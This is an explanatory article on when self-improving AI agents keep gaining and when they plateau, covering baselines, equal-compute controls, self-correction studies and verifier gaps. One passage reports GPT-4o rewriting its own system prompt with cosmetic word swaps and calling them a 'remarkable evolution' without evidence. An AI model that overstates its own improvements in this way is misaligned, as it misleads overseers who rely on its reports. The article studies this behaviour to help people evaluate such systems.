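# When self-improving AI agents keep getting better and when they level off

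## What a self-improvement loop is, and what levelling off and compounding mean

A self-improvement loop is a repeated cycle in which an AI system proposes a change or an answer, gets feedback on it, and keeps something that it uses in later attempts. Most systems now running such loops are agents, meaning language models that pursue a goal by acting, observing the result and acting again. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word "harness" for everything around the model that makes it an agent: the prompts, tools, memory and code that decides when to stop. An agent can improve through changes to its model's weights or to its harness. The harness is easier to inspect and edit, both for people and for the agent itself.

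In some self-improvement loops, the agent improves for a few rounds and then stops, while in others it keeps improving. In principle, improvement could also speed up if each gain made the next one easier to find.

### The four parts of a loop

In a coding agent that fixes bugs in a software repository, the proposer is the model, which writes a patch. The verifier is the suite of automated tests that comes with each bug. It runs the patched program and returns a pass or a failure, usually with an error message. The store is whatever is kept after the attempt, such as a file of notes, a library of scripts, a changed prompt or new weights. Reuse means bringing stored material into a later attempt, for instance by copying the relevant notes into the prompt. If nothing is stored, or the stored material is never reused, each new attempt is only another sample, unaffected by earlier ones.

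Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require only that a self-improvement cycle run without continuous human correction. The agent does not have to judge its own work, because they allow outside verifiers and even teacher models.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) trace one lesson through a whole loop in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. The example is hypothetical, but the steps are those of a system they built. An agent fails many tasks because it edits files and declares the job finished without running the check that would have exposed the mistake. The information that a check is required is already in its logs, so what it lacks is the habit of running one. The loop distils the failures into two memory entries and one skill description. It then tries candidate harness edits on the failed tasks, and adopts a new harness only if the agent scores higher on the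 full set of practice tasks. The remaining failures are caused by missing knowledge, which the loop addresses by training the weights. Finally, it deletes the notes that training has made redundant.

The tests in that story check only the patch. The rerun on the practice tasks checks the lesson that the loop drew from it, which can make the agent worse at other bugs when the patch passes. Even a good result on the practice tasks is weak evidence of improvement, because the loop chose its changes to do well on them. A held-out test gives stronger evidence, because it consists of tasks that the loop never uses and that the evaluator scores only at the end.

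### Retrying, carrying lessons over, and improving the improver

People use "self-improvement" for three things that differ a good deal in what they can lead to.

In the mildest form of self-improvement, called reflection, the coding agent reads its failing tests, writes a critique of its patch and tries again. This may fix the bug, but the agent is unchanged when it starts on the next one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts a revision as a lasting improvement of the agent only if it changes something reusable as well as the patch, even if the user keeps the better patch.

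A second kind of loop carries lessons across tasks. The agent may store text, code or skills and retrieve them later without changing its weights, which researchers call memory. Or its developers may train the weights on the results of past attempts, often with a verifiable reward, a training signal computed by an automatic check of correctness. Chen and colleagues order the methods used during deployment by how long their effects last. Revised answers last only for the episode, weight updates made during deployment last for a session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely.

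In both cases, the procedure that finds and selects improvements stays as its designers left it. Recursive self-improvement changes that procedure too. Liu and colleagues call the procedure the improver, meaning the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. For the coding agent, a change to the improver might be a new rule for choosing which failures to study, or a new way of turning a failure into a note. An agent that gets better at fixing bugs does not necessarily get better at finding improvements to bug-fixing agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, grades the evidence for recursive self-improvement. A revised improver that later rounds inherit gets one grade, and a revised improver that demonstrably produces larger gains gets a higher one.

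Tan and colleagues ran the kind of comparison that the higher grade requires. They let their loop improve a small open-weight model once, then continued from the result in two branches with equal budgets. One branch used the original improver. The other used a version that a supervising agent had rewritten after reading the record of the first round. Averaged across four coding, science and mathematics benchmarks, the original improver added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2. The rewriting had a separate budget that the comparison didn't count, so the advantage relative to the total budget is smaller than these figures suggest.

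### Accumulating, compounding and reaching a plateau

Suppose that each round's gain is *r* times the gain of the round before:

gₙ₊₁ = r · gₙ

After *n* rounds the total is g₁(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*), provided *r* is not 1. If *r* is below 1, the total can never pass g₁/(1 − *r*). For example, a first gain of 10 points with *r* = 0.6 leads to a total gain of at most 10/0.4 = 25 points. If *r* is 1, the total grows in a straight line, and if *r* is above 1, its growth accelerates.

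| r | Gain in round 5 | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | none |
| 1.2 | 20.7 | 74.4 | 259.6 | none |

A plateau is the stage at which the gain from each further round is too small for an evaluator to distinguish from noise. In the first row, the gain drops below one point in round 6. The plateau therefore starts in that round on a test that cannot detect gains smaller than one point, with about two points of improvement still to come.

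Gains accumulate when the system keeps them and they add up, which happens in all three rows. They compound when they raise the rate or size of later gains. An *r* above 1 shows compounding, but gains can also compound while the curve bends downwards, because earlier improvements may make the next one easier to find even as the easy improvements get used up. In the two branches that Tan and colleagues compared, the rewritten improver took larger steps in every round. Gains still fell from 7.2 points in round 2 to 1.4 in round 5 with the rewriting, and from 4.9 to 0.7 without it. The average *r* was roughly 0.58 with the rewriting and 0.52 without it, so even the loop with the better improver was heading for a plateau.

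*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from late September, finds systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but none that accelerates reliably. Whole research programmes need a fuller calculation than a single ratio, because the number of researchers and the supply of computing power also change.

The idea is much older than the systems. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, first issued in 2003, describes a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful. The program must skip any improvement it cannot prove useful, and nobody has built a full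 version. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast Good's claim as a question about rates of return. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to *k* further neutrons. The reaction dies away when *k* is below 1. In 1942 the reactor ran at *k* = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. The *r* in the recurrence is the same kind of number, and Yudkowsky's "fizzle", "combustion" and "explosion" correspond to *r* below, just above and far above 1. He added that the reactor is an illustration, not an argument about minds.

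### Why a score out of 100 has to flatten

A percentage score eventually levels off however much the agent improves, because it can't go above 100%. An agent at 80% has 20 points left, so it can gain two or more points in at most ten further rounds.

The effect can produce the same scores as a failing loop. Suppose the coding agent starts at 75% and in every round learns to solve 40% of the tasks it still fails. Its first gain is 10 points. The next is 40% of the remaining 15, or 6 points, and the one after that is 3.6. These gains follow the r = 0.6 curve with its limit of 25 points, even though the agent removes the same share of its failures each time. That share is called the normalised gain, and it equals the rise in the score divided by the distance that was left to 100%.

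Tan and colleagues put six leading models through three rounds of harness improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line. The mean score rose from 80.0 to 91.3, in steps of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points, so *r* was about 0.4. The normalised gains were 37%, 22% and 12%. If the ceiling alone had caused the slowdown, the normalised gain would have stayed at 37%, and the second and third steps would have been about 4.6 and 2.9 points. Something besides the ceiling therefore slowed the gains, though not necessarily the agents. The tasks left at the end are probably the hardest, and some may be faulty. One task is worth 1.1 points, so the third step was about one extra task per model. Tan and colleagues describe these models as compounding. The gains did accumulate, but they shrank each round, and because no run left out the first round's changes,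 we can't tell whether those changes helped the later rounds.

The effective ceiling is often below 100%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score any model has reached. The paper reports high saturation in 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examined. It uses "stagnation" for scores that cluster far from the ceiling, which may be due to the models, noise or defects in the test. The same distinction applies when a single agent's scores level off. Near the top of the scale, a plateau may only mean that the test can no longer measure improvement, but one at 40% needs an explanation.

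### Measures without a ceiling

One way round the problem is to measure how long a task the agent can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by timing human experts on each task and fitting a curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It has no upper limit in principle, but measuring it requires long enough tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate of about 12 hours for the model Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains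 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially on the new set, while models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement.

Another option is to fix a target result and measure the money, computing time or rounds needed to reach it. In the five-round comparison by Tan and colleagues, the original improver needed 4.0 rounds to gain 20 points, and the rewritten one needed 2.5.

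Leaving the percentage scale creates another problem, because *r* depends on the unit. A time horizon that goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 has gains of 1, 2 and 4 hours, so r = 2. Counted in doublings, the gains are 1, 1 and 1, so r = 1. Neither unit is obviously right. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A claim that gains are speeding up means little without a unit and a reason for choosing it.

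### Solving more often and solving more

A rising score also may not show what kind of progress the agent has made. Pass@1 is the chance that the agent solves a task in one attempt, and pass@*k* is the chance that it solves the task at least once in *k* attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An agent that fixes a given bug one time in twenty has a 92% chance of fixing it at least once in fifty tries.

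In practice *p* is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into that formula gives answers that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the usual remedy. The evaluator draws *n* attempts, counts the *c* correct ones, and computes the chance that a random choice of *k* among them contains at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

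Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@3 is 53%, whereas the naive formula gives 49%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the attempts must be independent. An agent that takes notes between attempts breaks that condition, so the evaluator must freeze the agent's store of notes before the attempts begin.

The evaluator also has to measure success on each task before averaging, because an average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. In METR's example, an agent running GPT-5 attempted tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. A loop that makes the agent succeed more often on the last group is doing elicitation, because the agent could already solve those tasks. Expansion means solving tasks that the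 agent never solved in many earlier attempts. The number of attempts has to be large because an agent with a one-in-twenty chance of solving a task would fail all six of METR's usual runs 74% of the time.

If a loop only elicits what a model can already do, its ceiling can be roughly measured in advance. Pass@1 can rise only to about what pass@k was, for a large *k*, before the loop began. Tan and colleagues argue that any loop that merely rearranges a model's existing abilities is a "closed amplifier", and that a genuine gain needs information from outside. But they count a verifier's results as outside information, so a coding agent with a test suite is not closed in their sense. Researchers disagree about how much training on such results adds.

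## Setting the baseline: how an agent performs without a feedback loop

An agent's score can rise from one round to the next even if the agent has learned nothing. Before attributing a gain to the feedback loop, an evaluator needs a baseline, which is the score the same system gets with the same budget when it carries nothing over from one attempt to the next.

### Why the baseline should be flat

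The argument has two premises. One is that the agent has the same weights, harness and memory at every attempt, so its chance *p(x)* of solving a given task *x* does not depend on how many attempts came before. The other is that the tasks in every round come from the same distribution *D*. The expected score in round *t* is then the average of *p(x)* over that distribution:

E[score in round t] = E[p(x)], with x drawn from D

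The right-hand side does not contain *t*. The expected curve is therefore a horizontal line, and any slope in the measured scores is noise.

An agent's score can vary widely between rounds by chance. If its true success rate is 50%, its score on 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 points, so 45% in one round and 55% in the next would not be unusual. Even if the agent is not improving, three successive scores will be in rising order about one time in six. If its developers plot the best score so far, the curve cannot fall, and after ten rounds it will have reached about 58% on average.

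### What can produce a trend without learning

Keeping a transcript of its earlier actions can change how an agent performs as the transcript grows. *TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing how agents improve during a task, measures this effect by running each agent with its full history and again with only the task description and the latest observation. It scores both runs from 0 to 100, giving credit for solving more tasks and for solving them early. In AlfWorld, where an agent must search simulated rooms for objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.9 with its history and 0.7 without. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes and can always see the whole grid, seven of 17 models did worse with their history, including Phi-4-reasoning, which scored 21.9 points lower. A growing context can therefore raise or lower performance, and clearing it between tasks returns the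 agent to the same starting state.

The environment can also carry information from one attempt to the next, even when the agent does not. If a coding agent's first attempt leaves a half-finished patch in the repository, the second attempt starts from there. A change in the mix of tasks can also change the score, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from 50% to 70%, its score rises from 60% to 72%.

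Repeated tasks are probably the most common source of confusion. For example, an agent with a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt has a pass@5 of 67%.

| Attempt | Chance of success at this attempt | Tasks solved at least once so far | Tasks solved for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 16% |
| 3 | 20% | 49% | 13% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 8% |
| 10 | 20% | 89% | 3% |

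The agent's skill is the same in every row, and on a new task it would again succeed 20% of the time. The third column still looks like a self-improvement loop approaching a plateau, because each round's gain is 0.8 times the one before, as in the recurrence for *r* = 0.8.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the curve flatten sooner. If an agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time, the cumulative share of tasks solved goes from 50% to 58% to 63% over three rounds and can never pass 67%. An evaluator who dropped the solved tasks after each round would instead see the success rate on the remaining tasks fall from 50% in the first round to 17% in the second.

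### The equal-compute control

The fair comparison follows from the retry calculation. If a loop spends a total budget *B*, the control spends *B* on independent attempts by the original agent, and the loop's contribution is the difference:

gain from the loop = score of the loop at B − score of independent attempts at B

Suppose the agent with a 20% success rate reads its test results, criticises its patch and tries again, and solves 60% of the tasks within five attempts. Its score has tripled, but five independent attempts would have solved 67%.

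The budget has to include the critiques. A first answer, a critique and a revision take three model calls, and each further round takes two more. Calls with long transcripts also use more tokens, so counting tokens or money is safer than counting calls. The control also needs the same way of choosing a final answer, so if the loop can run tests to see which attempt succeeded, the control must be allowed to run them too. Where there are no tests, the usual method is a majority vote among the independent answers.

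Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, compared a method in which three copies of a model answer a question and then debate it with a majority vote over the same number of independent answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Two rounds of debate, which used nine responses in total, raised the figure to 83.0%, but a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

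The first prompt also has to give the same instructions as the feedback prompt. Huang and colleagues reran an earlier self-correction method on a constrained-writing task with its original prompts, and self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. However, the feedback prompt spelled out requirements that the first prompt left vague. When they put those requirements in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

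### Why self-critique without new information seldom helps

An agent may criticise its own answer with no test results, search results or human comments to go on. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the arithmetic. Let *A* be the accuracy before revision, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

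Δ = (1 − A) · R − A · H

Revision helps only if *R/H* is greater than *A*/(1 − *A*). For a model that is right half the time, *R* just has to exceed *H*, but for one that is right 90% of the time, *R* has to be more than nine times *H*, because there are nine right answers that revision could spoil for every wrong one it could repair.

A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones will fail this condition whenever it starts above chance. If it gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right and then flips a tenth of its answers at random, it will on average correct 2 wrong answers and spoil 8 right ones. To gain from revision, the model has to be better at judging answers than at producing them, and whether it is depends on the task.

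In 2023, leading models mostly lost accuracy when they tried to correct their own answers without outside feedback. After two rounds of self-correction, Huang and colleagues saw GPT-4 fall from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of GSM8K, and GPT-3.5 fall from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Earlier papers had reported gains because they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, only slightly better than random guessing would have done. The questions have five options, so guessing among the untried ones would have corrected half of the errors in two rounds and raised accuracy to about 88%.

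### What newer models changed

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, now do much of their checking during the first attempt. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of reasoning models' responses, against 3–15% for comparison models. This checking belongs in the baseline, and it may leave fewer errors for a separate second pass to find.

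*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields and let them revise their answers for up to five turns. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist. Without guidance, the scores of commercial reasoning models changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. GPT-5, for example, went from 27.5% to 29.1%. When the researchers told the models which items they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of feedback, because the missed items came straight from the marking scheme, but it suggests that these models could usually correct an answer once they knew what was wrong with it.

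Self-correction works better when a model can check its own answers. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on SAT, a logic puzzle in which finding a solution is hard but checking one is easy. Revision raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's accuracy from 60.7% to 82.9%, and it changed no more than 2.1% of any model's answers from right to wrong. On a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.2 points. The study's baseline was a single answer, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

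Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks and found that revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on GSM8K, rising from 17.4% to 43.0%, although revision made 19.1% of its right answers wrong. Its starting score is very low for grade-school maths, and part of the gain may have come from fixing the output rather than the reasoning.

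Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, show how a second pass can raise a score without improving the answers. If a first answer runs out of space or ignores the required format, the scoring program marks it wrong. A second pass may then give the same answer in a readable form and appear to have corrected it. They split the change in accuracy into a part due to readability and a part due to changed answers. In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common, the readability effects were larger. In a smaller test of two very large models, revision raised scores by up to 27.5 points with no net gain from changed answers.

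*Beyond Output Critique* (2026), however, reports that repeated self-correction improved accuracy across models, mostly in the early rounds, although small models often turned right answers into wrong ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests why stronger models might stop improving sooner. GPT-3.5's correction rate rose through the third round, reaching 68%, while DeepSeek's stopped rising after the first, at 20%. Calculation slips, which are easier to catch on a second look than a badly set-up problem, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's.

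A model may also have the knowledge to correct an error and not use it. Tsui (*Self-Correction Bench*, 2025) planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared to be the model's own. Inserting the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of that shortfall without adding any information about the task. However, planted errors seem unusually easy to catch. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them.

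### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Changing the harness breaks the first premise of the flat baseline, but performance may stay the same. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before every conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. In every round, the model drafted a new version, tried it out in conversations it devised, and either adopted it or declared that it had finished. In a third of the 54 runs, Stroganov told the model to make itself better.

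GPT-4o, a model from 2024, declared itself finished in one of nine runs. Stroganov extended one of the other runs to 101 versions, and the model still did not stop. GPT-4o's prompts stayed at 200–300 words, but in the runs aimed at improvement, about 30% of the distinct words were new in each round, although nothing had been shown to need fixing. Between versions 49 and 50, the model kept the same eight sections, replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic", and described the change as a "remarkable evolution".

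To test whether such edits mattered, Stroganov generated answers to the same question under the old and new prompts and had the model itself judge them blind, in both orders. A preference counted only if the model chose the same answer both times.

| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
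| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' wins came from the first prompt they wrote, and their few later changes split evenly between better, worse and indistinguishable. The samples are small, and no outside test checked the judgements. Although 0 out of 20 GPT-4o changes made a detectable difference, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. But the models wrote 631 notes about their changes and never considered in them that an apparent improvement might be due to chance. A loop that adopts changes based on single conversations will keep adopting changes that only looked better by chance.

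### When an agent gets feedback and repeats itself

Outside feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) found that reasoning models often ignored correct solutions the researchers had given them. *TIDE* measures a related failure in agents. It defines a cycle as a series of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, or a single action that changes nothing. One cycle may be useful exploration, but an immediate repeat of the same cycle counts as a loop. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that are part of such repeats.

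Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, had a loop ratio of 32.0% in FrozenLake and 36.7% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 63.3% in FrozenLake. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at or below 0.2% in all five environments. *TIDE* describes the ratio as falling consistently with model size, but in its own results the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model looped more in FrozenLake than the 4-billion-parameter one, at 37.7%. Reasoning training doesn't guarantee a low ratio either, since Phi-4-reasoning's was 35.7% in WebShop.

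Agents tend to score lower on runs where they get stuck in loops. In recorded runs on OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, UI-TARS-72B-DPO scored 26.3 on runs without loops and 5.3 on runs with them. Hard tasks could cause both the looping and the failure, so removing the loops might not recover the whole difference. The agents also chose their looping actions with unusual confidence, which makes them less likely to try something else on the next turn.

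This matters for the retry calculation, which assumes independent attempts. An agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt solves 67% of tasks in five fresh starts. If it instead repeats its first failed action four times, it solves only 20%. Such an agent would do better if its harness deleted the transcript, including the feedback, and started again.

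## Checking whether the feedback can tell better work from worse

A loop keeps the attempts that its verifier scores highly, so it can improve only in ways that the verifier detects. Suppose the coding agent fixes 20% of bugs, and its verifier accepts 90% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 patches, the verifier accepts 18 of the 20 correct ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so 69% of the patches the loop keeps are correct. If the verifier also accepted 90% of wrong patches, only 20% of the kept patches would be correct, the same as without a verifier, however many patches the agent wrote.

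Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct, *a* the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Selection then raises accuracy by

p(1 − p)(a − b) / [pa + (1 − p)b]

The sign of the gain depends only on *a* − *b*. The gain is also zero when *p* is zero, because no verifier can pick out a correct answer that the agent never wrote.

A second verifier helps only if it brings new evidence. The odds that a patch is correct start at 1 to 4, and acceptance by one verifier multiplies them by *a/b*, which is 9. This raises the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%, and a second, independent acceptance raises them to 81 to 4, or 95%. If the second verifier makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at 69%. *Odds Law* (2026) uses information theory to show that no stack of checks can be more reliable than the evidence available to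 it allows. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, cites a test in which nine leading models acted as judges and made such similar errors that they counted for about two independent votes.

### The verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use the gain from selection to measure whether a model can learn from its own judgement. Let *Q(f)* be the average score of model *f*'s answers, and *Q(f | g)* the average after weighting those answers by the scores that verifier *g* gives them. The gap is

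gap(f, g) = Q(f | g) − Q(f)

The verification gap is the case where *f* and *g* are the same model. For the patches above, the gap is 69 − 20 = 49 points. The 100% ceiling limits this gap too, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, the normalised gain from selection on each question, averaged over all questions. If a model trains on the answers it selected, its score should rise by about the size of the gap, minus whatever it fails to learn.

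Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each question and judge each answer once. In mathematics, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before giving a verdict. The smallest models had no gap with nearly every way of asking for a verdict, although they got some answers right. The relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to pretrain the model.

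On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model, including one that answered 41% correctly. Checking who won a prize takes much the same knowledge as naming the winner. Sudoku gave the largest gap, but only for the largest models. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of 4×4 puzzles, and the solutions it favoured were right about 26% of the time. Checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in, but Qwen-2 7B still couldn't do it well enough to gain anything from judging its own solutions.

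*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) qualifies the result for trivia. The researchers taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, but in most models this gap closed as they saw the fact more often. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern across real facts that had been published more or less widely. However, the models had to reject false statements that the researchers supplied, which may be easier than rejecting their own plausible mistakes. When the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A loop that relied on such a model to check facts would let outdated ones through.

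The gap also depends on which model writes the answers. When Song and colleagues used one model to judge another, the gap rose with the judge's capability and fell with the writer's, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. A verifier that is good enough at the start of a loop may therefore become inadequate as the model writing the answers improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a model judge that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

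### How the gap closes

When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of answering, judging and training on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Sun, Liang and colleagues propose equations for this process in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025).

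Their model has two quantities, both measured as uncertainty, so lower is better. The solver's uncertainty, *Uₛ*, is high when the model assigns a low probability to the answers it gives. The verifier's uncertainty, *Uᵥ*, is the same measure for the answers that the model selects from several of its own attempts, after discarding those it scored badly. Training on the selected answers pulls the solver towards the verifier. The pull depends on the gap between them, *G* = *Uₛ* − *Uᵥ*:

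dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b)

dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here *t* counts passes through the training problems, called epochs, and *k* and *b* describe how strongly a gap of a given size drives learning. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, meaning that the solver improves faster than the verifier. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b)

The gap therefore shrinks exponentially towards *b/k*, and learning stops when it gets there. The solver's final level is

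Uₛ(∞) = Uₛ(0) − [α/(α − β)] · [G(0) − b/k]

For example, let the solver start at 100 and the verifier at 60, with α = 0.5, β = 0.1, *k* = 1 and *b* = 0.

| Epoch | Solver's uncertainty | Verifier's uncertainty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 83.5 | 56.7 | 26.8 |
| 2 | 72.5 | 54.5 | 18.0 |
| 5 | 56.8 | 51.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 50.2 | 0.7 |

The solver and verifier both end at 50. Each epoch's improvement is 0.67 times the one before, so the equations give a reason for the constant *r* in the recurrence for levelling off. If the verifier had started at 50 instead of 60, the gap would have been 50 and both would have ended at 37.5. Starting the verifier 10 units higher therefore leaves the solver 12.5 units higher at the end.

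Under the same formula, a weaker solver can finish ahead of a stronger one. If the verifier starts at 60, a solver that starts at 110 instead of 100 ends at 47.5. This is hard to believe, and it follows from the assumption that a wider gap always improves the verifier too. With β = 0, the solver would stop at the verifier's starting level, 60. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to produce answers did not make it better at checking them, although training it to check did make it better at producing them. That doesn't quite show that β is zero, because *Uᵥ* can fall simply because the model has better attempts to choose from.

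Sun and colleagues fitted the exponential curves to ten epochs of training. For Phi-4-mini, a small open model, the fit had an R² above 0.9 on two sets of maths problems and with two ways of judging answers. Its accuracy on MATH, the harder set, rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. The good fit is modest evidence for the theory, since most smooth curves that level off over ten points look roughly exponential. The verifier's uncertainty is also lower than the solver's partly by design, because the method favours answers to which the model assigns a high probability.

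### What a signal from outside changes

The equations assume that the verifier changes only in response to the gap, which is no longer true when a new outside signal also changes it. If the example system has settled at 50 and new test results move the verifier to 30, a gap of 20 reopens and the solver can improve to 25.

Sun and colleagues tried this by giving small models some answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On MATH, the outside answers added 3.4 points to the final accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B and 1.2 points to that of Phi-4-mini. On GSM8K, they changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction, but both models had reached almost 89% without them, close to DeepSeek's 91%. It made little difference whether the answers came early or late in training.

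True labels made a bigger difference in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), which used puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Each puzzle has a single provable solution. Gemma 3 4B started at 31.0% and reached 40.7% after one round of training on its own verdicts and 44.1% after three. One round on its own verdicts followed by one on true labels took it to 53.2%. The 1-billion-parameter version gained only 0.6 points from its own verdicts. But the 12-billion-parameter version reached 52.8% without true labels when it criticised and revised its answers over several turns, compared with 53.6% with them. Training without true labels can therefore work almost as well as training with them if the model is a good enough judge of the task.

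*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports a starker contrast when a system had to recover the hidden mechanism behind some data. Its accuracy on new data stayed at about 54% when it trained on its own output, but reached 99% when an independent verifier checked its proposals.

### What each source of feedback can detect

Chen and colleagues rank feedback in four levels: formal verifiers, the results of running something, judgements by trained or prompted models, and a model's confidence in itself. They observe that loops that use higher-ranked feedback have improved more, but they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The table divides the levels a little more finely.

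| Source | What it can detect | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Any invalid step in a formal proof | The formal statement may not express the intended problem |
| Unit tests | Wrong behaviour on the inputs they cover | Wrong programs pass when the tests miss a case |
| Answer key | A final answer that differs from the reference | Correct answers fail when written differently, and some references are wrong |
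| Outcome in an environment | Whether a whole course of action worked | The result arrives late and doesn't identify the action that caused it |
| Another model | Faults in work that no program can check | Wrong answers pass, especially if the wording suits the judge |
| The model itself | Mistakes that it notices on a second look | Confident mistakes pass |

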